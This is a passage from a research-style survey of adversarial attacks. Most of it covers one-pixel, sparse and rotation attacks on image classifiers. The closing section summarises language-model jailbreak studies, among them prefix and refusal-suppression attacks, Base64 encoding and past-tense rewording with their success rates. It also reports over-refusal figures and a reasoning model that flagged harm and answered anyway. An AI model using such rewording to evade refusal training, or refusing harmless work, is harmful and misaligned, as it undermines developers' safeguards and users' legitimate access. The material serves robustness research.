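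The 2018 follow-up is harder to reconcile with the linear explanation. Su and colleagues allowed five pixels to change but penalised large changes, and the values of those pixels changed by only about 19 units per channel on average. The total change was about 290 units, less than in the one-pixel attack, yet the attack fooled the three CIFAR-10 networks on 61 to 78% of images. For a linear model, this would require very sensitive pixels or many images close to a boundary. The networks may again have already misclassified some of the images, which would make the second possibility more likely.

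A more direct test is whether the gradient predicts the effect of changing one pixel completely. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested this partway through a search, when a few pixels of each image had already changed. For each remaining pixel, it compared the predicted and true effects on the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. The correlation was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 networks with ℓ∞ or ℓ2 adversarial training, −0.09 on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and between −0.21 and 0.04 on five ImageNet networks.

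The gradient is a poor guide to the effect of a full change in one pixel, because the slope can change a lot along the way. It still gives some information about which colour to use. On the nine CIFAR-10 networks, the signs of the gradient matched the best of the eight extreme colours in 26 to 36% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance.

The same experiments support another part of the linear explanation, that the effects of changing different pixels add up almost as they would in a linear model, at least for pairs of pixels. When the search changed one pixel and restored another, the combined effect on the margin was close to the sum of the two separate effects, with correlations of 0.95 to 1.00. This held even though the gradient predicts each separate effect badly.

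Linear approximations can also produce sparse attacks if the attacker keeps updating them. *SparseFool* (2018) treats the decision boundary near an image as flat and looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses it, measured by the sum of absolute changes to pixel values. Minimising this sum tends to concentrate the change in a few values. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) reports that a single step often failed because the boundary is flat only close to the image. SparseFool therefore re-estimates the boundary after each step.

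### The geometric case for few-pixel attacks

Su and colleagues also had a geometric reason for their experiment. Most attacks can change every pixel value and search a region around the image. A one-pixel attack searches along a small number of fixed directions, one for each pixel, but can go as far as the range of colours allows. It therefore shows how often a decision boundary crosses these directions, which an attack that changes all pixels together cannot show.

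On the Kaggle images, changing one pixel could move an average image into about two other classes. The all-convolutional network gave one picture of a dog all nine wrong labels, each with nearly 100% confidence, after a different one-pixel change for each label. Attacks often changed a cat's label to dog but rarely to car. For most pairs of classes, changes in the two directions were about equally common. The ship class in Network in Network was an exception, since ships were easily mislabeled as other things but other things were rarely mislabeled as ships.

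Su and colleagues suggest that the shape of each class's region, and how close its images lie to the boundary, could explain such differences. This reasonably describes where the boundaries lie, but it doesn't explain why training puts them there. The exceptions also differed from network to network, so we can conclude little from them about image classifiers in general.

Shamir and colleagues offered a more specific explanation for attacks that change a few values. They used the linear pieces of ReLU networks to ask how many input values an attacker must control to produce any chosen set of output scores. For a network with m classes, their answer is about m. The attack works like this:

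1. Choose m + 1 input values and hold all the others fixed.
2. Within the current linear piece, work out how those values affect the m output scores. There are enough of them to move the scores in almost any direction.
3. Move the scores towards those of an image from the target class until a unit switches on or off and a new piece begins.
4. Recalculate the effects in the new piece, and continue with the same input values until the scores match.

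The attack may take thousands of steps, but it keeps changing the same values, so its ℓ0 size never exceeds m + 1. Without the extra value, the attack would get stuck when the required direction reverses as soon as it enters a new piece.

Shamir and colleagues tested this on a small MNIST network with ten classes. By changing the same 11 pixels in different ways, they made an image of a 7 produce the output scores of any other digit. They found no such attack with ten pixels. In this theory, few-pixel attacks work because of the linear pieces, so it is hard to use such attacks as evidence against linearity in general.

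The theory's main weakness is that it allows pixel values darker than black or brighter than white. It also assumes that the attacker wants to control every output score. An attacker who will accept any wrong answer needs much less control, which may be why changing one pixel is sometimes enough.

### Following one pixel through a network

Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, compared the activity in each layer of a network before and after changing one pixel, and plotted the differences as "propagation maps". In a ResNet, the effect of a successful attack began in one small area and grew as it passed through the layers. In one example, the change strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's map.

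Unsuccessful changes often spread just as far as successful ones. In one case, a changed pixel strongly affected the last layer, but the network's confidence in the correct class fell only from 100% to 99%. The average maps for 318 successful and 682 failed attacks were also very similar, although the failed attacks tended to start further from the centre of the image. A strong effect in the last layer may be necessary to change the answer, but it isn't sufficient.

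In another experiment, Vargas and Su tested whether the pixel's position matters by taking successful attacks and applying the same change to a different pixel.

| Network | Original attack | Same change at a random pixel | Same change at a neighbouring pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 59% | 4.9% | 33.1% |
| ResNet | 33% | 3.1% | 31.3% |

The first column gives the share of correctly classified images that the original attack fooled, and the other columns give the share of those successful attacks that still worked after the move. Position matters, though not down to the exact pixel. Vargas and Su conclude that the weakness lies in receptive fields, the patches of the image that feed into particular units. Neighbouring pixels share most of their receptive fields, which would explain why about a third of the attacks still worked.

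However, neighbouring pixels also tend to show the same part of the same object. A convolutional layer applies the same weights everywhere, so adding the same value to a distant pixel produces much the same initial response in a different place. Much of the difference must therefore come from what the image shows there or how later layers use that response. The experiment did not separate these causes from the effect of receptive fields.

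### Later attacks and current networks

Later sparse attacks mostly dropped differential evolution and allowed more pixels. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) used a simpler random search. It swaps some of the changed pixels for random new ones, gives these random extreme colours, and keeps the change only if it brings the network closer to a mistake. It beat all the other black-box and white-box attacks tested in the paper on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

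*GreedyPixel* (2025) changes pixels one at a time. It worked better on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, where a limited number of queries covers a smaller share of the pixels. The attack in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses the gradient to suggest pixels but accepts a change only if the true loss improves.

| Network | Pixels changed | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
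| CIFAR-10, ordinary ResNet | 5 | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary ResNet | 10 | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, five networks with ℓ∞ adversarial training | 20 | 3.1–8.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet with adversarial training on sparse attacks | 20 | 58.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 with ℓ∞ adversarial training | 50 | 7.7% |
| ImageNet, XCiT transformer with ℓ∞ adversarial training | 50 | 26.4% |

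Training a classifier against small changes to every pixel value gives little protection against large changes to 20 pixels, which are only 2% of a CIFAR-10 image. Training on attacks that change only a few pixels makes such attacks much harder when pixel values must stay within the valid range. Shamir and colleagues had predicted that adversarial training would not remove few-pixel adversarial examples, but their prediction allowed values outside that range.

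The network in the fourth row also shows signs of gradient masking. The better of two versions of a purely gradient-based attack left 80.5% of its images correctly classified, while Sparse-RS, which uses no gradients, left only 61.4%.

XCiT, a vision transformer, withstood the attack better than the convolutional networks on ImageNet. One transformer is too few to show that its design is the reason, and every attack in these experiments changed at least three pixels. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, examined 32 studies and found almost no standard tests of one-pixel attacks on vision transformers or on the image encoders of models such as CLIP, which links pictures to text. They warn that this gap does not show that newer networks are safer or more vulnerable.

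Many of the studies in the review propose faster ways to find the pixel, including searches modelled on bees, moths and swarms. One variant ran 57 times faster than differential evolution. Other studies apply the attack to medical images and traffic signs, which may help people who test classifiers in those fields. Few explain why some pixels matter so much more than others. The one-pixel attack made sparse changes well known and helped establish them as a separate threat model, but most evidence about how such changes work comes from experiments that changed several pixels.

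## Rotations and shifts

Tilting a photograph by 20° changes nearly every pixel, many of them by a lot, so the change is large in ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ0 size, but a person still recognises what the photograph shows. In 2017, Engstrom, Schmidt and colleagues reported in *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice* that rotating and shifting an image was enough to fool image classifiers, including an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist small changes to every pixel. The final version, *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2019), added CIFAR-10, ImageNet and several defences.

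### Three numbers to choose

The attacker chooses an angle θ, a horizontal shift δu and a vertical shift δv. Measured from the centre of the image, the pixel at position (u, v) moves to

u′ = u · cos θ − v · sin θ + δu

v′ = u · sin θ + v · cos θ + δv.

With a rotation of 30° and a horizontal shift of 3 pixels, a pixel ten places to the right of the centre moves to (11.7, 5). New positions rarely fall on the pixel grid, so the attack averages neighbouring pixels, and it fills the empty corners with black. It can rotate the image by up to 30° in either direction and shift it along each axis by up to about 10% of the image's size, which is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet.

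Engstrom and colleagues compared three ways to search for a harmful combination:

- The gradient attack computes how the loss changes with each of the three numbers and takes many small steps uphill, as PGD does with pixel values.
- Grid search tries every combination on a regular grid. In 2017 this meant 49 shifts and 100 angles, or 4,900 versions of each image.
- Worst-of-10 draws ten random combinations and keeps the one with the highest loss. It needs only the network's outputs.

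The table shows the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks in the 2019 paper.

| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient attack | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the gradient attack had full access to the network, yet it lowered accuracy slightly less than a single random transformation did and far less than ten random tries.

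The random tries also show that the network is much easier to fool on some images than on others. If every CIFAR-10 image had the same 61% chance of being classified correctly after a random transformation, only 0.7% would be classified correctly on all ten tries, but 20.1% were. For most images, only a few transformations on the grid fooled the network, but for a sizeable minority, at least a fifth did. Ten random tries have an 89% chance of including a transformation that fools the network if a fifth of all transformations do, but only about a 10% chance if one in a hundred does.

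Rotations reduced accuracy more than shifts did. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 66.2% under the worst shift alone and to 24.7% under the worst rotation alone. On MNIST, shifts reduced accuracy by 10 percentage points and rotations by 28, but the two together reduced it by 73.

The MNIST result had been even worse in 2017, when grid search reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 0.01%. The finer grid used in that search explains at most part of the difference. Accuracy under a single random transformation, which uses no grid, was also lower in 2017 (81.9%, compared with 94.2% in 2019), so the networks probably differed too.

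### Why gradients fail here

Gradient attacks work well when the loss keeps rising along the path they take. Suppose the loss for an image is 0.1 at 0° of rotation, rises to 0.4 at 5°, falls back to 0.1 at 10° and reaches 3 at 17°. An attacker who follows the slope from 0° gets stuck at 5°, but a grid search with one-degree steps also tests 17°.

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against rotation and shift and found many such low peaks. The MNIST plots had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where an attacker can learn almost nothing from the slope. The angles that fooled an ImageNet network were often scattered, so a network might misclassify an image at one angle, classify it correctly at a larger one and misclassify it again at a still larger one.

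For attacks on pixel values, by contrast, Mądry and colleagues had found that PGD reached similar losses from many starting points. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that the difference arises because rotations and shifts have so few parameters. An attacker who can change thousands of pixel values can usually find some direction in which the loss still rises, but one who can change only three numbers may not. Having so few parameters also makes grid search practical.

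A gradient attack can therefore make a defence look much stronger than it is. One ImageNet network, trained on randomly rotated and shifted images, had an accuracy of 66.0% on unaltered images and 66.1% under the gradient attack, but grid search cut its accuracy to 32.9%. This false robustness came from the choice of search method, whereas the false robustness found after one-step adversarial training came from a change in the network during training.

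### Ruling out simpler causes

Rotating an image pushes its corners out of the frame, so a network might fail because part of the object is missing. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues placed the images on a larger black canvas, which kept everything in view, and trained new networks on them. Grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet. The ImageNet accuracy was about half of what it had been with cropping, so missing corners don't explain the failures.

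The black corners might also have confused the networks, so Engstrom and colleagues replaced them with mirrored parts of the picture. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy still fell to 5.4%. The filling did matter, however, for networks trained on transformed images. One trained only with black corners kept 59.9% accuracy under grid search with black corners but 40.6% with mirrored ones, so some of what it had learned was specific to black corners.

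The networks may have failed because they saw too few tilted images in training. Data augmentation, which trains a network on randomly altered copies of its images, tests this explanation. Random rotations and shifts raised accuracy under grid search from 26.0% to 95.8% on MNIST and from 2.8% to 58.9% on CIFAR-10, so unfamiliarity explains most of the failure on MNIST and much of it on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, augmentation raised accuracy under grid search by only 1.5 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 10 points.

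Training against small ℓ∞ changes did not help either. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way kept 6.0% accuracy under grid search, and an ordinary one kept 2.8%. On MNIST, the ℓ∞-trained network was less robust, keeping 1.2% accuracy compared with 26.0% for the ordinary one. Most of the damage on MNIST seems to come from shifts. The worst shift alone reduced accuracy to 89.8% for the ordinary network and 34.1% for the ℓ∞-trained one.

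Engstrom and colleagues call the two kinds of weakness "orthogonal", meaning that protection against one gives little against the other. They had first thought that the attacks strengthened each other. In the 2017 version, small ℓ∞ changes lowered the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network's accuracy by 2.1 points, random rotations and shifts lowered it by 20, and the two combined lowered it by 40. In the 2019 paper, which covered more datasets, they found that the combined effect was roughly the sum of the separate effects.

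The linear explanation of FGSM does not account for why rotations fool classifiers, because a rotation makes large changes to the image without matching each pixel's change to the gradient.

### Training on the worst of ten

Ordinary augmentation lowers the average loss over random transformations, and rare failures hardly affect an average. If a network fails on 2% of an image's transformations, a single random draw will usually miss the failures, and ten draws have an 18% chance of including at least one.

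Engstrom and colleagues drew ten random transformations of each training image and trained on the one with the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues had used the same objective to train against pixel attacks, but they searched for high-loss images with PGD instead of random sampling.

Their second defence works at test time. The network classifies several random transformations of the image it receives and returns the most common answer. If the attacker has found one of the few angles that fool the network, turning the image a little further will often restore the correct answer.

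| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |
| Random augmentation | 95.8% | 58.9% | 32.9% |
| Training on the worst of ten | 97.3% | 69.2% | 52.8% |
| Best combination of worst-of-ten training and voting | 98.5% | 81.5% | 56.5% |

All of these figures are accuracies under grid search. On ImageNet, training on the worst of ten raised accuracy by 21 points over ordinary training without reducing accuracy on unaltered images. Defences usually reduce that accuracy more, but the network still failed under attack on many images that it classified correctly when they were unaltered.

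Voting works only if the network usually classifies randomly transformed images correctly. Voting lowered the ordinary MNIST network's accuracy under attack from 26.0% to 18.8%. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it raised accuracy under attack by 5 points but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 12 points.

Engstrom and colleagues expected that a more reliable search during training would help further. But drawing more random transformations soon takes a lot of computation, and gradients are not an adequate replacement for random sampling.

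### Which changes count as small?

In the 2017 paper, Engstrom and colleagues asked what makes an altered image "visually similar" to the original. Most earlier researchers had answered by limiting the size of the change under an ℓp measure such as ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ0. Two images that are close by such a measure usually look alike, but a rotated or shifted image can look like the original without being close to it.

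Carlini and colleagues defended ℓp limits as a minimum test, and their argument still holds despite this objection, but passing the test is weaker evidence of robustness than it had seemed. The ℓ∞-trained MNIST network did well on the test, but the 2017 grid search reduced its accuracy to 0.00%.

Gilmer and colleagues made a broader criticism in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They looked for real attackers who would have to start from a particular image and change it imperceptibly, and found few convincing cases. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could knock the sign over. Someone who wants to upload a banned picture can crop or tilt it as much as they like, provided that viewers still get the content. The image has to serve the attacker's purpose, but it doesn't have to stay close to an original. This account fits well with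 the phishing pages that NIST describes, whose makers cropped and blurred images.

But an image's purpose is hard to measure, whereas an ℓp limit lets two researchers run the same test. Limits on rotation and shift are just as precise, although someone has to choose them, and a 30° tilt is easy to see. Engstrom and colleagues proposed combining rotations and shifts with pixel distances as a next step towards a better measure of similarity.

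That still leaves out many harmless changes. In *Beyond Lp Norms* (2021), Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang studied 24 physical transformations, including changes in geometry, lighting and weather. A longer list makes the test more demanding, but it can't show that a network will withstand a change that isn't on the list.

Fawzi and Frossard had already measured this weakness in 2015 with Manitest, a method for finding how large a geometric transformation a classifier could tolerate. They found that deeper convolutional networks tolerated more, and that data augmentation helped considerably. Engstrom and colleagues also credit two groups that independently fooled networks with spatial transformations in 2017, though those attacks needed more than rotations and shifts. Their own paper added evidence that rotations and shifts were enough, along with the comparison of search methods and the test of ℓ∞-trained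 networks.

### Shifts of one pixel

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found that moving an image by one pixel could drastically change a network's output. Unlike the one-pixel attack, which recolours a single pixel, this shift moves the whole image and adds no new colours.

Azulay and Weiss used four procedures to make such pairs of images. In one, they chose a random square within a photograph and resized it to 224 by 224 pixels, the networks' input size. They then moved the square one pixel diagonally in the original photograph and resized the new selection in the same way. The two images were almost identical, apart from a thin strip along the edges.

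Shifting an image can change a network's answer because the network shrinks the image as it passes through the layers, and this step depends on how the image lines up with the pixel grid. The result was surprising because a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, so its output moves with the image, a property called equivariance. Many people assumed that the final answer would therefore stay the same, which is called invariance.

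Shifting an input can change a network's summary of it, even when the content stays the same. For example, a pooling layer might keep the larger value of each pair in the strip 0, 0, 1, 1. The pairs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the output is 0, 1, with an average of 0.5. Shifting the strip one place to the right, with the last value wrapping around to the front, gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The pairs are now (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the output is 1, 1, with an average of 1. Shifting it one more place gives 1, 1, 0, 0, and the average returns to 0.5.

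Engineers call this aliasing. Under the sampling theorem, a standard result in signal processing, one should remove fine detail before keeping fewer samples, and Azulay and Weiss pointed out that common networks skip this step. Zhang's 2019 paper *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* proposed blurring before each reduction. In the example, the layer would first take the larger of each value and its right-hand neighbour at all four positions, then average neighbouring results, and then keep every second one. The final average would be 0.75 both before and after the one-place slide.

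Azulay and Weiss also explained that data augmentation was not enough because networks learned to tolerate shifts only in images that closely resembled their training images. They found that blurring and heavier augmentation each only partly solved the problem.

In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) examined another cause, the use of separate weights for separate positions in the last layers of VGG-16. They replaced most of those layers with an average over the whole image. This reduced the average relative loss of performance under shifts of up to 50 pixels from 0.09 to 0.05 on a 160-class subset of ImageNet. To avoid black borders, they tiled copies of each picture before moving it. A regular pattern of sensitivity remained, which they traced to the pooling layers because the effect weakened when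 the shift was a multiple of the pooling window, as in the example above.

Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, describe vision transformers as more sensitive to small shifts than standard convolutional networks. Their transformer uses operations that avoid aliasing and a form of attention whose output shifts with the image, even when the shift is a fraction of a pixel. It resisted adversarial shifts better than other models of similar size and remained competitive in accuracy.

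Large training sets had not solved the problem by 2024 either. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss found that a one-pixel shift significantly changed the representation (the list of numbers a model computes to describe an image) of about 40% of test images in leading models such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2. Some networks are designed to give exactly the same output when pixels shifted off one edge of an image reappear at the opposite edge. Realistic one-pixel shifts, which bring new content in at the edge, still fooled those networks 11% of the time.

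### Unusual poses and common corruptions

Turning a photograph only roughly imitates turning the object in it. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn et al., 2018) used 3D models to turn the objects themselves. It rendered objects, such as vehicles, that networks recognised in their usual positions, and showed them from many other angles. The networks misclassified 97% of the possible poses. ResNet-50 also misclassified 99.4% of the poses that Inception-v3, another ImageNet network, misclassified.

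Many of these poses were far from anything in the training photographs, so the errors show a failure to generalise more than a weakness to slight changes. The high rate of transfer fits that explanation, because two networks trained on the same photographs have the same gaps in their training.

In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich built a benchmark to test classifiers on common corruptions rather than changes chosen by an attacker. It included 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage, each at five levels of severity. They also applied gradual changes, including shifts and rotations, and counted how often a network changed its answer. They found that ResNets, though much more accurate than AlexNet, had almost no advantage in relative robustness to corruption.

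Such benchmarks mostly measure average performance, which can hide rare failures. In the 2019 rotation experiments, the ordinary ImageNet network was only about half as accurate under the worst transformation on the grid as under a random one. Average accuracy is more relevant when a camera is mounted slightly crookedly, while worst-case accuracy is more relevant when someone uploading an image can try several angles.

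### From workshop paper to publication

The first version of the rotation paper appeared at a 2017 workshop on machine learning and security. It was short and tested only MNIST. The 2019 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) rejected a later version with the same title.

ICLR 2019 rejected the paper, which had received review scores of 8, 6 and 5. Its average of 6.33 ranked 366th among the conference's 1,579 submissions, according to *Crawl and Visualize ICLR 2019 OpenReview Data* by the GitHub user shaohua0116. The conference accepted about four in five papers with that average, so the rejection was somewhat unlucky on the scores alone. The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted the work for a talk later in 2019, under the title *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*.

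ICLR also rejected two related papers, one by Azulay and Weiss, with scores of 7, 7 and 5, and Zhang's paper on blurring, with scores of 6, 5 and 5. Both appeared elsewhere in 2019. The corruption benchmark received scores of 7, 9 and 9 and ranked third overall. The scores do not reveal the reviewers' reasons, but they show that reviewers disagreed about the rotation paper. A rejection in 2018 or 2019 was a poor guide to how useful work on simple transformations turned out to be.

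The new title reflects a change in the paper. Besides supporting the old title's claim that simple transformations could fool a network, the study compared search methods, tested explanations and offered defences.

### Tests on vision-language models

Researchers have since run similar tests on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) compared several kinds of harmless change, including shifts, rotations and text laid over the image. Of these, rotation changed the answers most often for every open model tested except Qwen2.5-VL-7B. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have replaced, were also very sensitive to simple changes such as shifts.

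*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, on multiple-choice questions about images. Each of four runs used 3,500 images and several altered versions of each. For about 16 to 17% of the images, at least one shifted version changed the model's answer, and padding or cropping had a similar effect. Across all kinds of alteration, the share was 37.6%.

These figures resemble worst-of-10 results more than average error rates, because an image counts if even one answer changes. They also measure consistency rather than accuracy, so a change from wrong to right counts as a flip too.

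There is also some evidence of stability. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) compared how four vision encoders, the parts of such models that process pictures, represent upright and rotated images. The representations stayed very similar for rotations of up to 30°, the range that Engstrom and colleagues had allowed. This result is hard to compare with the 2024 result for one-pixel shifts because the two studies used different transformations and different criteria for a change. Similar representations also do not guarantee the same answer, since a small difference can change the answer when an image lies close to a decision boundary.

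Complete invariance would not always be desirable in these models. A classifier that only has to name the animal in a photograph can ignore the image's orientation, but a model that must also answer questions about the photograph needs to keep that information without letting it change the name of the animal. *RotBench* (2025) tests whether models can identify how far an image has been rotated, and the models it tested could not reliably distinguish 90° from 270°.

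## Two simple findings about how language models refuse

In 2024, researchers found that changing the tense of a refused request, which takes no more skill than rotating a photograph, was often enough to make a language model answer it. This showed a gap in what refusal training covers. Another group found that year that refusal training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, and proposed this as a single cause of several known weaknesses.

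### Refusal training and two reasons it fails

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. The model will then continue almost any text, harmful or not, so developers train it further on example answers and on people's judgments of which answers are better. Refusal training is the part of this fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. No training set can include every wording of every harmful request, so the model has to generalise from examples.

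Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why jailbreaks get past refusal training. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a request that makes the first two goals conflict with the third. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does, so a model may understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse.

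They used both ideas to design attacks and tested them on 32 harmful requests based on the developers' own safety tests. One attack exploited competing objectives by dictating how the answer should begin. With GPT-4, it worked on seven requests, but on only two when the dictated opening was a neutral greeting. Another attack ruled out the usual ways of refusing and worked on eight requests, but on none when its rules were reversed. The numbers are small, but these controls suggest that the content of the instructions mattered, not just their presence.

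To test mismatched generalisation, Wei and colleagues wrote requests in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text. The attack worked on 34% of requests with GPT-4 but only 3% with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly could not read them. GPT-4's greater ability had therefore created a new weakness, and Wei and colleagues argued that larger models and more data alone would not solve the problem.

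Training a model against one kind of attack did not protect it from others. A popular role-play jailbreak worked on 75% of requests with GPT-4 but on none with Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role play. Yet for every request, at least one of the other attacks worked on Claude. Wei and colleagues could confirm their explanations only indirectly, because they had no access to the models' weights or training data.

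### Requests in the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who had earlier studied the collapse of one-step adversarial training, ran the tense experiment in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024). They took 100 harmful requests in ten categories from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite each one as a question about the past, up to 20 times with different wordings. They counted the attack as successful on a request if at least one answer was harmful.

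GPT-4, Llama-3 70B and a set of fixed rules each judged the answers. Llama-3 was stricter than GPT-4 because its instructions required an answer to give specific harmful details. The table shows some of the 2024 results, all judged by GPT-4 except those in the column marked "stricter judge".

| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Past tense, stricter judge | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
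| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% | 94% |

A single past-tense attempt succeeded on 57% of requests, so allowing 20 attempts explains only part of the rise in the attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 1% to 88%. All 20 attempts failed on 12% of requests, whereas four would have succeeded on about 97% if every request had the same 57% chance. Some requests were therefore much harder to disguise than others. For most models, the attack worked on nearly every request about hacking or fraud, but less often on requests about harassment or sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests of the latter kind contain words that trigger a refusal in any tense.

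The future-tense test was the main control. If any change of tense had the same effect, the past-tense and future-tense results would match. They differed widely for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but for GPT-4o the future tense still had a 61% attack success rate. The rewriting also turned instructions into general questions, which may account for much of the effect on GPT-4o. Testing present-tense questions would have been a useful further control.

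Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two possible reasons for the difference between the tenses. The training data may contain more harmful requests about the future, or models may treat questions about history as more innocent. They did not test either one.

### Teaching a model to refuse in the past tense

If the failure comes from a gap in the training data, adding the missing examples should fix it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They mixed different amounts of ordinary conversation into the training data and counted how many of 100 harmless requests on similar topics the model wrongly refused.

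| Share of refusals in the fine-tuning data | Success of the past-tense attack | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The model learned to refuse past-tense requests that it had not seen in training, which supports mismatched generalisation as the explanation. But a model that refuses more of everything will also refuse more past-tense requests, and the experiment did not test training on extra present-tense refusals for comparison. The row for 2% is the most informative because the attack's success rate fell by 50 points while wrongful refusals rose by only 3.

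Wrongful refusals were still a problem in 2026. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave 141 biology prompts to three successive versions of Claude Opus. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically, but 4.7 refused 23 more prompts, 21 of them harmless and two borderline.

### Do newer models have the same gap?

OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a request before answering it, were still vulnerable to the past-tense attack in 2024. The attack succeeded on 78% of requests to o1-preview when GPT-4 judged the answers, and on 50% with the stricter judge. Many of the answers were too general to help an attacker much.

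In a December 2025 test, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gave unsafe answers much more often when harmful requests were in the past tense than when they were in the future tense. For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) wrote 60 requests about harms relevant to Nigeria, such as local fraud schemes, and put each into several tenses in English and Hausa. Across the three models, 60.0% of answers were unsafe in the present tense, 84.4% in the past and 42.8% in the future. In English, GPT-5.1's share of unsafe answers rose from 38.3% in the present tense to 83.3% in the past.

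These figures cannot be compared with those from 2024 because the requests were different and the models answered most of them even in the present tense. The models were also more cautious with the future tense than with the present, whereas in 2024 they were less cautious with it. In both studies, the past tense produced the most harmful answers.

There is little direct evidence on the language models of 2026. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested a related method, which rewords a request persuasively and tries it once. The method succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Claude Fable 5, 3.00% on Opus 4.8 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. These low rates suggest that simple rewording has become much less effective against some models, though the study did not test changes of tense, and the success rate was highest on the newest of the three models.

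A model that resists one attack may still be weak against another. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reran 30 published attacks on ten models, using the same requests and the same judge throughout. Some models were much more robust than others, and the kinds of attack that worked varied from model to model.

The gap also extends to image generators. In *A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal*, Mukhopadhyay (2026) tests a version of the attack that adapts to the model's replies and reports success rates of 83%, 67% and 100% on three generators. The past tense was again more effective than the future.

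### How the past tense resembles a rotation

The past-tense attack and the rotation attack both make an ordinary change that anyone could make by hand, and both work better with several random tries. Both also got past defences built for a different attack. R2D2's developers had trained it against GCG, an attack that uses gradients to find text that, when added to a request, makes a model comply. The past-tense attack still succeeded on 98% of requests to R2D2, although it was already weak against direct requests. Training an MNIST network against small pixel changes had not protected it from rotations and shifts.

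The comparison is weaker on what counts as a mistake. Rotating a picture of a cat doesn't change the correct label. But asking how people did something in the past is a different request from asking for instructions, and a historian might deserve an answer. Whether the model has failed depends on how much usable detail it gives, which explains why the choice of judge changed GPT-4o's result by 23 points.

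Language models may also fail for a different reason than image classifiers do. A classifier that mislabels a rotated cat has failed to recognise it. But summaries of o1-preview's reasoning often included a note that a past-tense request might be harmful, and the model then answered anyway because the question was historical. Wei and colleagues make the related point that jailbreaks in general aim to bring out a model's unsafe abilities rather than cause an error.

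### A safety measure a few tokens deep

The past-tense study shows when a model fails to refuse, but not how refusal training changes the model. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured that change in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* by comparing two open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with the versions their developers had trained to be safe.

The measurement uses 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer:

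1. Give the base model and the safety-trained model the same request and the first few tokens of the harmful answer.
2. Record the probabilities that each model assigns to every possible next token.
3. Calculate how far apart the two sets of probabilities are.
4. Add the next token of the harmful answer and repeat.

The distance in step 3 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

sum over all tokens t of p(t) · log(p(t)/q(t)),

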